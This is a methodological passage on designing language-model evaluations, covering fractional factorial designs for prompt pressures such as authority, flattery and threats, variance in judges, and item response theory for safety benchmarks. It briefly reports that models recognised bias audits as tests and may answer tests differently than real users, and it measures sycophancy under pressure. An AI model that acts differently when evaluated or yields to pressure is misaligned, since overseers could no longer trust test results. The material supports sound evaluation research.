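Interactions can account for more variance than any main effect. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school maths lessons. They analysed the squared gap between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's students learned, so the percentages below describe error, not the ratings. The model accounted for 7% and the prompt for 2%. The combination of model, rating task and transcript accounted for 19%, and the combination of model, prompt and transcript for 14%. Changing the prompt therefore affected the error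 on particular transcripts more than the overall error. However, the 2% estimate for the prompt is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%.

The main source of inconsistency differs between judge models, even on the same task. Feng and colleagues found that variation between repeated calls made up 76% of total disagreement for a Qwen judge and 88% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest source was the order of the two candidate replies. A pilot on one judge is therefore weak evidence of how many repeated calls another will need.

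### Variation in the effect itself

None of these figures can replace τ, the standard deviation of a manipulation's effect across items. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, items accounted for about 45% of the variance in sycophancy on the log-odds scale, but that share reflects how much items differ in their overall tendency to elicit sycophancy, and those differences cancel out of a manipulation effect. The regression did not let the effect of each pressure vary across items, so it provides no estimate of τ.

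*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested whether repeating a statement in a simulated social media feed changes how models rate it. Differences between statements accounted for 24.3% of the variance in ratings, differences between the simulated feeds for 25.3%, and all the fixed effects together, including repetition, for 6.4%. Here too, the published variance components describe variation in the ratings, not in the effect of repetition.

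An estimate of τ also needs the correction for chance variation described earlier. Feng and colleagues showed why with a control in which the supposedly different wordings were identical, so the true wording variation was zero. With two calls per cell, the standard estimate was 0.041, while their corrected estimate, which compares distinct calls within each cell, was −0.005. On another set of items, the correction reversed which of two judges appeared more sensitive to wording.

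The same study simulated how to divide 1,536 calls between items and repeats. When the items were similar, 8 items with 16 repeats were best, and the variance was about a tenth of that from 128 items with one call per cell. When the items differed more, 32 items with 4 repeats were best. Repeats helped more here than the earlier advice to use as many items as possible would suggest, because Feng and colleagues were estimating the difference in error between two voting schemes. That difference involves products of noisy frequencies, and repeats reduce the noise in those products especially quickly. A variance component also depends on squares and products, so a pilot that estimates τ needs more repeats per cell than the main evaluation, which estimates only an average.

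### One template is a sample of one

When an evaluator puts "As a professor of chemistry, I can tell you the answer is oxygen" before 500 questions, the results show the effect of that one sentence. A claim of authority could be worded in thousands of other ways, with different titles, tones and lengths. The evaluator has sampled one wording from that population, which is like sampling one question from a benchmark.

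Let ω be the standard deviation of the effect between wordings of the same pressure, and *W* the number of wordings tested. Ignoring any tendency of particular items to react to particular wordings, the variance of a main effect becomes

ω²/*W* + (τ² + 4σ²/(*CR*)) / *N*

Suppose ω is 5 percentage points. In the design with 500 items and 16,000 calls, the standard error with one wording is then 5.1 points, not the 1.0 calculated earlier. Running the full grid of 160,000 calls would leave it at 5.1, but using five wordings with the original 16,000 calls would reduce it to 2.5. The extra wordings require no extra calls if the evaluator spreads them over those already planned, for instance by replacing exact repeats. Without exact repeats in some cells, however, the evaluator cannot separate chance variation from reactions to wording. Methods such as PromptEval can also estimate results for many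 wordings without running each one on every item.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) shows how a design can separate the effect of a trait from the effect of the wording used to express it. The researchers had 1,000 complaints rewritten in the styles of 36 personas, made two separate sets of rewrites, and presented the answer options in six orders. Persona effects that appeared in both sets accounted for only 1.58% of the variance within complaints. With a single set, the quirks of each rewrite would have been counted as persona effects.

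If the evaluator cares about one exact text, such as a jailbreak prompt already in circulation, ω drops out and a single wording is enough. The conclusion must then be about that text rather than the type of pressure. For example, An and colleagues' coefficients strictly apply only to the fixed passages they used. No study discussed here provides ω for authority, flattery or threats.

### When the test affects the answer

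Features of a test other than its wording can change results as much as the effect under study. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models to look for demographic bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name, which signalled race and gender. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four together. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction.

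Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome. The interval for the difference between those effects includes zero, so the position effect was not reliably larger. Rewording the instructions made no detectable difference. Of these two features of the prompt, only position had a demonstrated effect, which an evaluator can balance by rotating the order of candidates.

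The models also recognised the purpose of the obvious tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the earlier requests and asked what they were for. When the applications were identical, the models called 89% of the requests fairness or bias tests in their own words, and 100% when choosing from a list of purposes. When the applications varied in quality, which disguised the comparison, the figures were 2% and 70%. The models also chose this purpose from the list for 74% of disguised sets with no demographic comparison, so the list was probably suggesting the answer. They ranked all the identical applications as ties, even when only a hobby differed, so those sets could not reveal a preference. A stock threat pasted before an exam question may be just as recognisable, and a model may respond to it differently than it would to a real user.

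As a check on their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran reran a subset of the hiring requests with new wording, and the racial difference in ratings appeared to change by 0.32 points. In that subset, however, applicants with Black names had different applications from the others, and those applications had lower average ratings even under the original wording. Comparing the names on the same applications reduced the change to 0.01. Dropping cells from a grid can produce the same false effect unless the remaining cells stay balanced.

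## Running a planned fraction of the conditions

With 16,000 calls and 500 items, the evaluator can make 32 calls per item, enough to run half of the 64 conditions once. Some cells must stay empty, and the choice of cells determines which effects get mixed together. In a *fractional factorial design*, the evaluator chooses the conditions by an algebraic rule and can therefore list which effects will be mixed before making any calls.

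### Three pressures in four conditions

Take a claim of authority (A), flattery (B) and a threat (C), and code each as +1 when on and −1 when off. The full grid has eight conditions. To run only four, the evaluator can use every combination of A and B and set the threat by multiplying their codes, so that C = AB. The error rates here are invented:

| Authority (A) | Flattery (B) | Threat (C = AB) | Error rate |
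|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 10% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 20% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 20% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 40% |

Suppose the threat does nothing. Authority and flattery each add 10 points to an error rate of 10%, and using both adds a further 10 points beyond their separate effects. The threat is on exactly when authority and flattery are both on or both off, so the average error rate is 25% with the threat on and 20% with it off. The threat appears to have a 5-point effect, but subtracting these averages gives its main effect plus half of the interaction between authority and flattery, and here all 5 points come from the interaction.

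This is called aliasing, and C and AB are aliases of each other. Extra items and repeats do not fix this, because they only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### Sixteen conditions for six pressures

The running example adds an appeal to the majority (D), a show of certainty (E) and reality denial (F). For a 16-condition fraction, the evaluator runs every combination of A, B, C and D and sets the other two by

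E = ABC and F = BCD

Certainty is then on whenever exactly one or all three of authority, flattery and threat are on. With each letter marking a pressure that is on, the 16 conditions are the neutral prompt, AE, BC, DF, ABD, ABF, ACD, ACF, BDE, BEF, CDE, CEF, ABCE, ADEF, BCDF and all six together. Each pressure is on in eight conditions, never alone, and each of the eight on/off combinations of any three pressures appears twice.

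To find the aliases, note that any column of codes multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written I. Multiplying both sides of E = ABC by E gives I = ABCE, and multiplying F = BCD by F gives I = BCDF. The product of these two words is AB²C²DEF, which reduces to ADEF. Together they form the *defining relation*:

I = ABCE = BCDF = ADEF

Multiplying an effect by each word gives its aliases. For authority, A = BCE = ABCDF = DEF, so its main effect is aliased only with interactions of three or more pressures. For the interaction between authority and flattery, AB = CE = ACDF = BDEF. The 15 two-factor interactions fall into seven alias groups: AB with CE, AC with BE, AD with EF, AF with DE, BD with CF, BF with CD, and AE with both BC and DF.

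A large estimate for AB could therefore mean that authority works better alongside flattery, or that a threat works better alongside certainty. A small estimate could result from two large interactions with opposite signs cancelling out. The evaluator can choose which pressure gets which letter, and should assign the letters so that the most plausible interactions fall in separate groups.

### Resolution

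Designs like this one are classified by their resolution, written as a Roman numeral. Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, credit Box and Hunter (1961) with the idea. In a fraction of resolution R, no effect involving *c* factors is aliased with an effect involving fewer than R − *c* factors. In practice, R is the length of the shortest word in the defining relation.

- Resolution III: main effects mix with two-factor interactions. The four-condition example has I = ABC.
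- Resolution IV: main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but those interactions mix with one another. The 16-condition fraction for six pressures is of this kind.
- Resolution V: two-factor interactions mix only with interactions of three or more factors. Five pressures reach this in 16 conditions with E = ABCD.

A poor rule for setting the extra factors can waste a design. Lin and Stufken give an example with seven factors in 16 runs, where E = AB, F = BCD and G = AD. The main effect of A then can't be separated from the BE and DG interactions. Setting E = ABC, F = BCD and G = ACD uses the same 16 runs but gives resolution IV, so no main effect is mixed with a two-factor interaction.

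With six pressures, the rule F = ABCDE selects 32 conditions and gives a resolution VI design, since its only defining word is ABCDEF. Running those 32 conditions once on 500 items takes 16,000 calls, as many as running the 16-condition fraction twice, and estimates the main effects just as precisely. The larger fraction also separates all 15 two-factor interactions, so it is the better choice unless the evaluator needs a repeat in every cell.

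*The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) notes that dropping conditions does not by itself improve precision when the error variance is constant and the number of calls stays the same. Dropping conditions helps when each additional one costs money to write or check, or when an item can receive only a few calls.

### Follow-up runs that separate aliases

An evaluator who finds a large estimate for AB + CE can run more conditions to find out which interaction caused it. The usual method is a fold-over, which repeats the fraction with some codes reversed. Reversing all six codes here would reproduce the same 16 conditions, because every word has an even number of letters. Reversing only authority gives 16 new conditions, in which ABCE and ADEF equal −1. In the combined 32 conditions, only BCDF is still constant.

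The authority-flattery interaction is now separate from the threat-certainty interaction, but BC is still confounded with DF, BD with CF, and BF with CD. Adding any second quarter of this grid leaves one four-letter word in the defining relation, which produces three such pairs. An evaluator who had planned 32 conditions from the start could have avoided all of them.

A targeted follow-up takes fewer calls. With the other four pressures off, the evaluator runs authority alone, flattery alone and the two together, and compares the results with those from the neutral prompt in the first runs. On 500 items this takes 1,500 calls. It measures the interaction only in the absence of the other pressures, and it assumes that the model has not changed since the first runs. Rerunning the neutral prompt for another 500 calls would check for a change in the model's baseline.

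### Half and a quarter of a published grid

The 32-condition experiment by An and colleagues crossed two system messages with four styles of pressure, each present or absent. A half fraction would have kept the 16 conditions in which the product of the five codes is −1. These are the prompts with no pressures (the neutral prompt), two or four under the accuracy message, and those with one or three under the message that prioritizes user satisfaction. The experiment would have needed about 480,000 cells per model instead of 960,000.

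This half has resolution V. It identifies all ten published coefficients, including the baseline, and the six interactions between styles of pressure that the published regression left out. Each two-factor interaction is confounded with the interaction of the other three factors. For example, the interaction between the system message and reality denial is confounded with the three-way interaction of directive control, personal derogation and conditional approval.

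A quarter fraction has only eight conditions, too few to estimate ten coefficients separately. Suppose the evaluator runs every combination of the system message, directive control and personal derogation, then sets the code for reality denial to the product of the codes for the system message and directive control, and the code for conditional approval to the product of those for the system message and derogation. The estimate for reality denial then includes the interaction of the system message with directive control, and the estimate for directive control includes the interaction of the system message with reality denial. The table adds the published coefficients for yielding that each estimate combines, assuming that interactions of three or more factors are zero.

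| Model | Reality denial, full grid | Reality denial, quarter | Directive control, full grid | Directive control, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +2.34 | +2.04 | +0.95 | +0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.25 | −0.07 | −0.27 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.63 | +0.66 | +0.31 | +0.34 |

The quarter fraction would have given roughly the right answer for GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, but for Gemini it would have reversed the sign of reality denial's effect and nearly tripled the apparent effect of directive control. Every eight-condition fraction of resolution III mixes at least two of the system message's interactions with main effects. The evaluator can choose which interactions these are, but must know in advance which ones are large to choose well.

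### Checking a fraction against what it left out

No published manipulation test seems to have compared a fraction with its own full grid. The coefficients from An and colleagues cannot be used for this comparison because their regression omits interactions of three or more factors, which are what would make the half fraction wrong. The stored responses could be used, without any new model calls, by fitting the regression to 16 conditions and predicting the other 16.

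*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) provides another grid that would allow such a check. Two open models received the sum "3+2=" after every combination of eight instruction settings and ten worked examples, five of them wrong, for a total of 8,192 prompts per model. The components' individual effects together explained 72% of the variation in one model's score and 77% in the other's. The score came from the models' token probabilities, so random sampling of answers cannot account for the remaining 23% to 28%. Most of it presumably comes from combinations of components. However, one sum is a narrow basis for conclusions about other items.

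The closest thing to a check comes from model training. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model: an attention gate (G), a different optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), expert layers (E) and a hybrid form of attention (H). Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen using the defining relation I = GMSEH, with two random seeds each. This is the same type of half fraction as the one proposed above for the system message and four pressures.

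The interaction estimates from the two seeds had a correlation of 0.94. One of the largest estimates was +0.0116 nats (the unit of prediction loss) for the interaction of G and M. That estimate could equally reflect the three-way interaction of S, E and H, and Sengupta points out that repeating the runs cannot show which interaction is responsible.

Sengupta also trained the plain model with all five changes off, which was not among the 16 combinations. This allows a test of the assumption that higher-order interactions are negligible. Under that assumption, the effect of adding the gate to the plain model is

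effect of G alone = G − (GM + GS + GE + GH)

With the published estimates for the first seed, this comes to 0.0021 − 0.0014, or almost zero. The measured effect was a reduction of 0.019. If the runs' errors were independent, with Sengupta's estimated standard deviation of 0.0036, the gap would be nearly four standard errors. The gap is small next to the 0.098 gained from expert layers, but as large as the average benefit of extra normalisation. Estimates from the fraction ranked the big effects sensibly but mispredicted the baseline. In a manipulation test, the baseline would be the neutral prompt. This is only one condition outside the fraction and one seed, but it is a good reason to run the neutral prompt even when the chosen fraction omits it.

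Sengupta's data also show a problem with estimating noise from a fraction. With one seed, the model has as many coefficients as runs, so no data are left to estimate the error. Lenth's method, a standard workaround, infers the noise from the spread of the estimated effects, assuming that most are zero. Because many of the effects were real, it estimated the standard deviation of a run at about 0.020, nearly six times the value from repeated runs. An evaluator with hundreds of items does not need this workaround, because the spread of the effect across items gives the standard error.

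### Different conditions for different items

Different items in an evaluation can run under different conditions. The evaluator can divide the 64 conditions into eight sets of eight and assign each item one set. Each item then needs eight calls, and the items together cover all 64 conditions.

The following set contains the neutral prompt:

neutral, ABC, ADE, BDF, CEF, ABEF, ACDF, BCDE

Each pressure is on in four of the eight conditions, and every pair of pressures appears in all four combinations equally often. The evaluator makes the other seven sets by reversing one or more of D, E and F in all eight conditions. Reversing D, for example, turns the neutral prompt into D and ADE into AE.

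Each set alone has only resolution III, so the estimate of one pressure's effect on one item mixes with interactions. The signs of those interactions in the estimate change from set to set. In four sets, the majority appeal is on when the codes of authority and flattery match, and in the other four it is on when they differ. With equal numbers of items in each set, the interaction of authority and flattery therefore raises the estimated effect of the majority appeal on half the items and lowers it on the other half. The interaction cancels from the average over all items, and the difference between the two halves gives an estimate of it. An item's general difficulty still cancels from all of these comparisons and mixes only with four three-factor and three four-factor interactions, which are constant within each set.

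This design is poor for finding out which items are vulnerable, because the effect on any single item remains ambiguous. Differences between items in their interactions also add to the apparent variation in the main effects. Seven of the eight sets lack the neutral prompt, so measuring flip rates requires extra neutral calls on those items. The evaluator should assign items to sets at random within each question type. Otherwise, a set that happens to receive hard items will make its conditions look harmful.

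Eight sets suit a large pool. With 2,000 items and one call per cell, the design takes 16,000 calls and tests each condition on 250 items. With only 500 items, two sets of 32 are better. Half the items get every condition with an even number of pressures on, and the other half get every condition with an odd number. The number of calls and the number of items per condition stay the same, but only the six-factor interaction is confounded with item difficulty. Giving all 500 items the same 32 conditions would take just as many calls but leave the other 32 conditions untested. Using both sets ensures that the data include the worst of the 64 conditions, though each condition's rate is estimated from only half the items.

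Data from a design that covers every condition can also show whether a smaller design would be safe next time. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* gives a way to test the assumption that a fraction would need, using these data. An evaluator could rotate conditions for the first few models and move to a fixed fraction only if the interactions it would ignore are small.

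### Arrays, optimal designs and random draws

Fractions built by multiplying codes are one of several ways to choose conditions. For six pressures, the main options compare as follows.

| Plan | Conditions | What affects the estimate of a main effect |
|---|---|---|
| One pressure at a time | 7 | All interactions, since the other pressures are always off |
| Twelve-run orthogonal array | 12 | One third of each interaction between two other pressures |
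| Resolution IV fraction | 16 | Interactions of three or more pressures |
| D-optimal design with all two-factor interactions | 22 or more | Partial mixtures with whatever the model omits |
| Resolution VI fraction | 32 | The interaction of the other five pressures |
| New random draw for each call | Up to 64 | Chance imbalance, which adds noise |

An *orthogonal array* of strength *t* is a list of conditions in which any *t* factors appear in all their combinations equally often. The 16-condition fraction has strength three, one less than its resolution. Fractions built from products of two-level codes need a power of two conditions, but arrays of strength two exist for multiples of four. In the 12-run array that Lin and Stufken show, the third factor has a correlation of one third with the interaction of the first two, so they are only partly aliased. This makes 12 conditions attractive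 for a rough screening of many pressures. However, with six pressures, each main effect picks up a third of each of ten interactions, some with a plus sign and some with a minus.

Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, recommend arrays of strength three, which can test seven factors in 16 runs instead of 128. They note that these arrays keep two-factor interactions from biasing estimates of main effects but do not identify the interactions. In their example with a DeepSeek model, they ran all 16 combinations of four prompt features on a single proof exercise, so it does not show whether a fraction would have been enough.

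*D-optimal designs* suit irregular problems, such as those where factors have different numbers of levels or some combinations make no sense. The evaluator specifies the regression, and an algorithm swaps conditions in and out to maximise the determinant of XᵀX, where X is the table of codes for the chosen conditions. A larger determinant means less joint uncertainty about the coefficients. The algorithm does not protect against interactions the evaluator left out of the regression.

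In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) used this method on systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Eight design choices with two to five options each gave 30,720 combinations. They planned 242 runs to estimate 232 coefficients, including all two-way interactions. No three-way interaction they checked had a correlation above 0.30 with a two-way interaction, but a stricter limit of 0.10 to 0.20 could not be met with 242 runs.

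They completed only 167 runs. Twelve failed, and they dropped the 63 that used GraphRAG, an indexing method, after it showed no benefit in a separate test. With fewer runs than coefficients, they could no longer jointly test all the interactions as planned, so they examined the pairs one by one. The plan had only ten runs to spare. Dropping GraphRAG also relied on the kind of isolated test they had set out to question. An evaluator who expects refusals or timeouts should plan for more conditions than the regression needs.

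Levy and colleagues also show that one-at-a-time results can mislead. The isolated results for the three techniques that helped retrieval most implied a combined gain of 47%, but a pipeline with all three gained 17%. That pipeline differed from the starting point in other ways too, so interactions among the three may not explain the whole shortfall. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%. On a different outcome, whether the retrieved text supported the answers, isolated results implied a gain of 28% and the best full pipeline gained 32%.

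*Conjoint studies*, which come from market research, draw the conditions at random. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked 12 models to choose one of five invented hotels. They randomised seven attributes of each hotel (rating, number of reviews, date of the latest review, replies from management, chain membership, price and eco-certification) and its place in the list. The seven attributes allow 432 different hotels and about 15 trillion ordered lists of five. They gave each model 3,024 lists.

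The main quantity in such a study is the average marginal component effect, which is a main effect on the probability scale. It is the change in the chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the random values of all the others. Baig and colleagues estimated it by linear regression, with standard errors clustered by list because the five hotels in a list compete for one choice. A top rating raised the chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, the highest price lowered it by 30.0, and replies from management made no detectable difference. In simulations run before the study, the smallest reliably detectable effect was 1.8 to 2.9 points for the attributes and list position, and 5.4 points for the interaction between rating and number of reviews.

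Random draws work well when there are many of them. If an evaluator drew 16 conditions once and used them for every item, the codes of two pressures would typically have a chance correlation of about 0.25, and adding items would not reduce it. Drawing a new condition for each of 16,000 calls brings the typical correlation below 0.01. Within any one item, though, the pressures would still be somewhat unbalanced, so the effects of the other pressures would not cancel exactly. Rotated sets avoid this noise without requiring more calls. Random draws are more convenient when factors have many levels, or when the evaluator wants some pressures to appear more often than others. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) studies such random designs, in which adjustable "dosages" determine whether the result resembles a full grid or a fraction.

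### Fifteen prompt components in 21 prompts

The most direct comparison of these approaches on a language model concerns helpful instructions rather than manipulation. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) considered 15 components that people add to prompts for maths problems, such as "Think through this step by step." Every prompt contained exactly three components, because long lists of instructions can confuse a model. Each design used 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, with each prompt at temperature zero, so each design took 4,200 calls.

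Fractions built by multiplying codes do not work when every prompt must have exactly three components on. Xie and colleagues instead searched for designs in which all components appear about equally often, as do all pairs of components. Twenty-one prompts have 63 places for the 15 components, so each component can appear four or five times. The prompts can include at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so at least 42 pairs never appear. The design can estimate only main effects, and any interactions are mixed into those estimates.

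The search needs a weight that sets how much balance between components counts relative to balance between pairs. Xie and colleagues ran a pilot of 800 calls with each component alone, then used simulations to tune the weight for three, four or five active components. They compared the tuned designs with an untuned version and with designs chosen by several established criteria, at random, or by a greedy method that adds one prompt at a time. They analysed each design's results with a regression on all 15 components and with a lasso regression, which drops weak components. They counted a component as a robust finding if both methods flagged it.

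For each design, the test on new problems compared a prompt containing the three components with the highest coefficients against a prompt with no components. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors where available.

| Design | Imbalance between pairs | Components flagged by both methods | Change from the "best" three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for three | 34 | 3 | Zero or below |
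| Tuned for four | 24 | 4 | +1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Tuned for five | 46 | 0 | +1.8 ± 1.6 |
| Balanced, untuned | 28 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Random | 138 | 1 | +1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Greedy | 54 | 0 | −2.1 |

The designs tuned for three and four showed that setting up equations and drawing tables hurt accuracy, and that working step by step and solving each part separately seemed to help. The random design confirmed only the harm from equations. Some of its components appeared much more often than others, so the largest standard error among its coefficients was 2.9 times the smallest. In the greedy design this ratio was 7.6, and no component passed both methods.

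Balance matters for precision, but the evidence that the tuned designs are better at finding effects is weak. The untuned design was about as balanced as the tuned ones but recovered only one component. Xie and colleagues write that each tuned design recovered three or four, although their results list none for the design tuned for five. The regression also had only 21 prompts for 15 components. With that little data, it would explain about 70% of the variance in pure noise, and it explained 74% to 95% across the designs. The paper reports 10 residual degrees of freedom, but 21 prompts minus 15 coefficients leaves 6. If the tests used 10, they were too lenient.

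The results on the new problems do not show that one design is clearly better either. Eight of the nine designs correctly identified a harmful trio, and these trios lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The exception was the design tuned for three, which had done well on the original problems. The random design's harmful trio lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. The helpful trios each raised accuracy by about one standard error, and the random design matched the one tuned for four. Xie and colleagues reply that nobody would have had reason to trust the random design's ranking beforehand. That is reasonable, but it justifies distrust of the random design more than it shows that the tuned designs are better. Each method also produced only one design, so luck in the choice of 21 prompts could explain much of the difference.

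The rule that every prompt has three components may partly explain the trouble with the helpful trios. None of the 21 prompts is empty, so the regression compares components with one another rather than with a prompt that has no added instructions. When each component appears equally often, the coefficients must sum to zero, so even if all 15 components lowered accuracy, the least harmful would get positive coefficients. The model also had little room to improve, because it already solved about 83% of the problems with no added instructions. A manipulation test with a fixed number of pressures per prompt would likewise make the weakest pressures look protective, so the evaluator would have to add the neutral prompt to the design.

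## Choosing fewer items with item response theory

In the running example, using the 16,000 calls on 50 random items instead of 500 nearly triples the standard error of a main effect, from 1.0 to 2.9 points. Choosing the 50 items more carefully might reduce that increase. Some items separate robust models from weak ones, while others get the same answer from nearly every model. Item response theory provides a rule for choosing items, using the answers of earlier models to distinguish the two kinds.

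### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The usual form is the two-parameter logistic (2PL) equation. It gives the probability that language model *m* answers item *i* correctly:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ᵢ)))

Here *θ*ₘ is the model's ability, *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty and *a*ᵢ is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a correct answer, and discrimination sets how steeply that chance changes with ability around this point. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if *a*ᵢ is 1 and an 88% chance if *a*ᵢ is 2. In a safety test, "correct" means the safe response, and "ability" means the tendency to give it.

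An item is of little use for measuring a model that is almost certain to pass or fail it. Its Fisher information at a given ability is

*I* = *a*ᵢ² × *P*(1 − *P*)

and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one over the square root of the total information. Twenty-five items of exactly the right difficulty give a standard error of 0.4 if their discrimination is 1, and 0.2 if it is 2. With the weaker items, reaching 0.2 would take 100 of them. But steep items help only near their own difficulty. Two units away, an item with a discrimination of 2 has an information of 0.07, less than the 0.10 of an item with a discrimination of 1.

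To calibrate the items, the evaluator needs a table of right and wrong answers with a row for each past model and a column for each item. The usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. It averages the probability of each model's row of answers over that distribution and finds the item parameters that make the whole table most probable. The assumed distribution also fixes the scale, since adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

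Once the item parameters are fixed, the evaluator can estimate a new model's ability from any subset of items, because the equation adjusts for the subset's difficulty. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated security products that each faced only some of the possible attacks. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order, because some had faced mostly easy attacks. Ranking them with the 2PL equation recovered the true order exactly. Kang generated the data from the same equation, so the result shows how well the method works when its assumptions are true.

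### From 14,000 questions to 100

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to published results for 395 language models. They used a version of the equation with several dimensions of ability, fitted it to three-quarters of the models, and grouped MMLU's 14,000 questions into 100 clusters with similar parameters. The short test contains the question nearest the centre of each cluster, weighted by the cluster's size. To estimate a new model's full score, they combined its weighted average on those 100 questions with the equation's predictions for the rest.

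The estimates for the remaining models were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and in a random split almost none were off by more than 4. For a model with 65% accuracy, a simple random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 3.8 points on average, so the curated test was about as accurate as a random sample of roughly 350 questions. The error stayed near 2 points when the test models were newer than the calibration models.

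The next large study, *metabench* (Kipnis et al., 2025), used data from more than 5,000 models and 28,632 items from six benchmarks. It divided the range of abilities into bins and kept the most informative item in each. With fewer than 3% of the items, it reconstructed scores on the individual benchmarks with a typical error of 1.24 points and the total score with a typical error of 0.58 points.

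Item response theory may not be the best way to predict a benchmark score. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) chose questions that were informative about the total score but not redundant with one another, then predicted the total with a regression that allows for pairs of answers. This consistently gave smaller errors than existing methods, except when there were very few past models to learn from. They note that metabench's method needs many models and does poorly with the 30 they typically used. Item response theory is attractive for manipulation tests because its terms have a meaning and an evaluator can add terms for pressure.

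### Eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of these methods on safety data. They tested 192 models once on each of 5,255 items from eight benchmarks, at temperature zero. The benchmarks cover refusing harmful requests, wrongly refusing harmless ones, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. After dropping unscored items and items on which every model got the same result, they fitted a separate 2PL equation to each benchmark. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, which leaves plenty of room for choosing good items.

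The eight benchmarks measure more than one thing. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (0.65). The third factor is less certain, because some statistical criteria favoured only two.

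They then split the models at random 20 times. Each time, they calibrated the items on 75% of the models and replayed short tests on the stored answers of the other 25% to see how well a few items recovered the full result. They compared these tests with random sets of the same size, drawn in the same proportions from each benchmark and scored with the same adjustment. The first results are for fixed tests of 25 items.

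| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The gains are real but uneven, and for contextual harm choosing the items hardly mattered.

Adaptive tests, which choose each item using the answers so far, did best when very short. Ten adaptive items estimated the scores on three benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard) with 18–34% lower error than ten random ones. The paper's reported 97–99% cut in cost is relative to running each benchmark in full. If the error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, 15 to 23 random items would have done as well as the ten adaptive ones. Most of the saving therefore comes from accepting the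 precision of a ten-item test rather than from choosing the items adaptively.

The advantage narrowed to 4–21% at 25 items. By 50 items, random samples matched or beat adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks. According to Maia Polo and colleagues, this is probably because a random sample's average is unbiased and becomes more precise as the evaluator adds items, while predictions from an imperfect equation stay biased. An evaluator who can run 50 items per benchmark may therefore gain nothing from calibration.

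Item choice helped more with the average over all eight benchmarks. Twenty-five adaptive items had 22% lower error than 25 random ones, and random sampling needed about 55 items to match that error. The average makes sense only after reversing the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures how often models answer harmless requests, so its scores fall as models refuse more. With 25 random items, this reversal raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any method of choosing items achieved. Evaluators who average over several pressures should likewise first check that the pressures push models in the same direction.

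*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found the same unevenness on six safety benchmarks. Adaptive testing cut the number of items about a hundredfold where item discrimination varied widely, and much less where it was uniform. But an evaluator has to calibrate a benchmark's items to find out which kind it is.

### Item parameters from few models

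A sample of 192 models is small compared with the thousands of people who usually take a human test. If, by chance, all the abler models pass an item and all the others fail, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If nearly every model passes, the estimated difficulty can diverge towards minus infinity. Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination favours these chance splits, just as reporting the worst of 64 conditions favours unlucky samples.

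Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by fitting the equation separately to two halves of the models. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Regularising the fit with prior distributions that make extreme parameters less plausible, a small change to the software, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. But information depends on the square of discrimination, so an item that keeps 68% of its discrimination has less than half the information estimated from the first fit.

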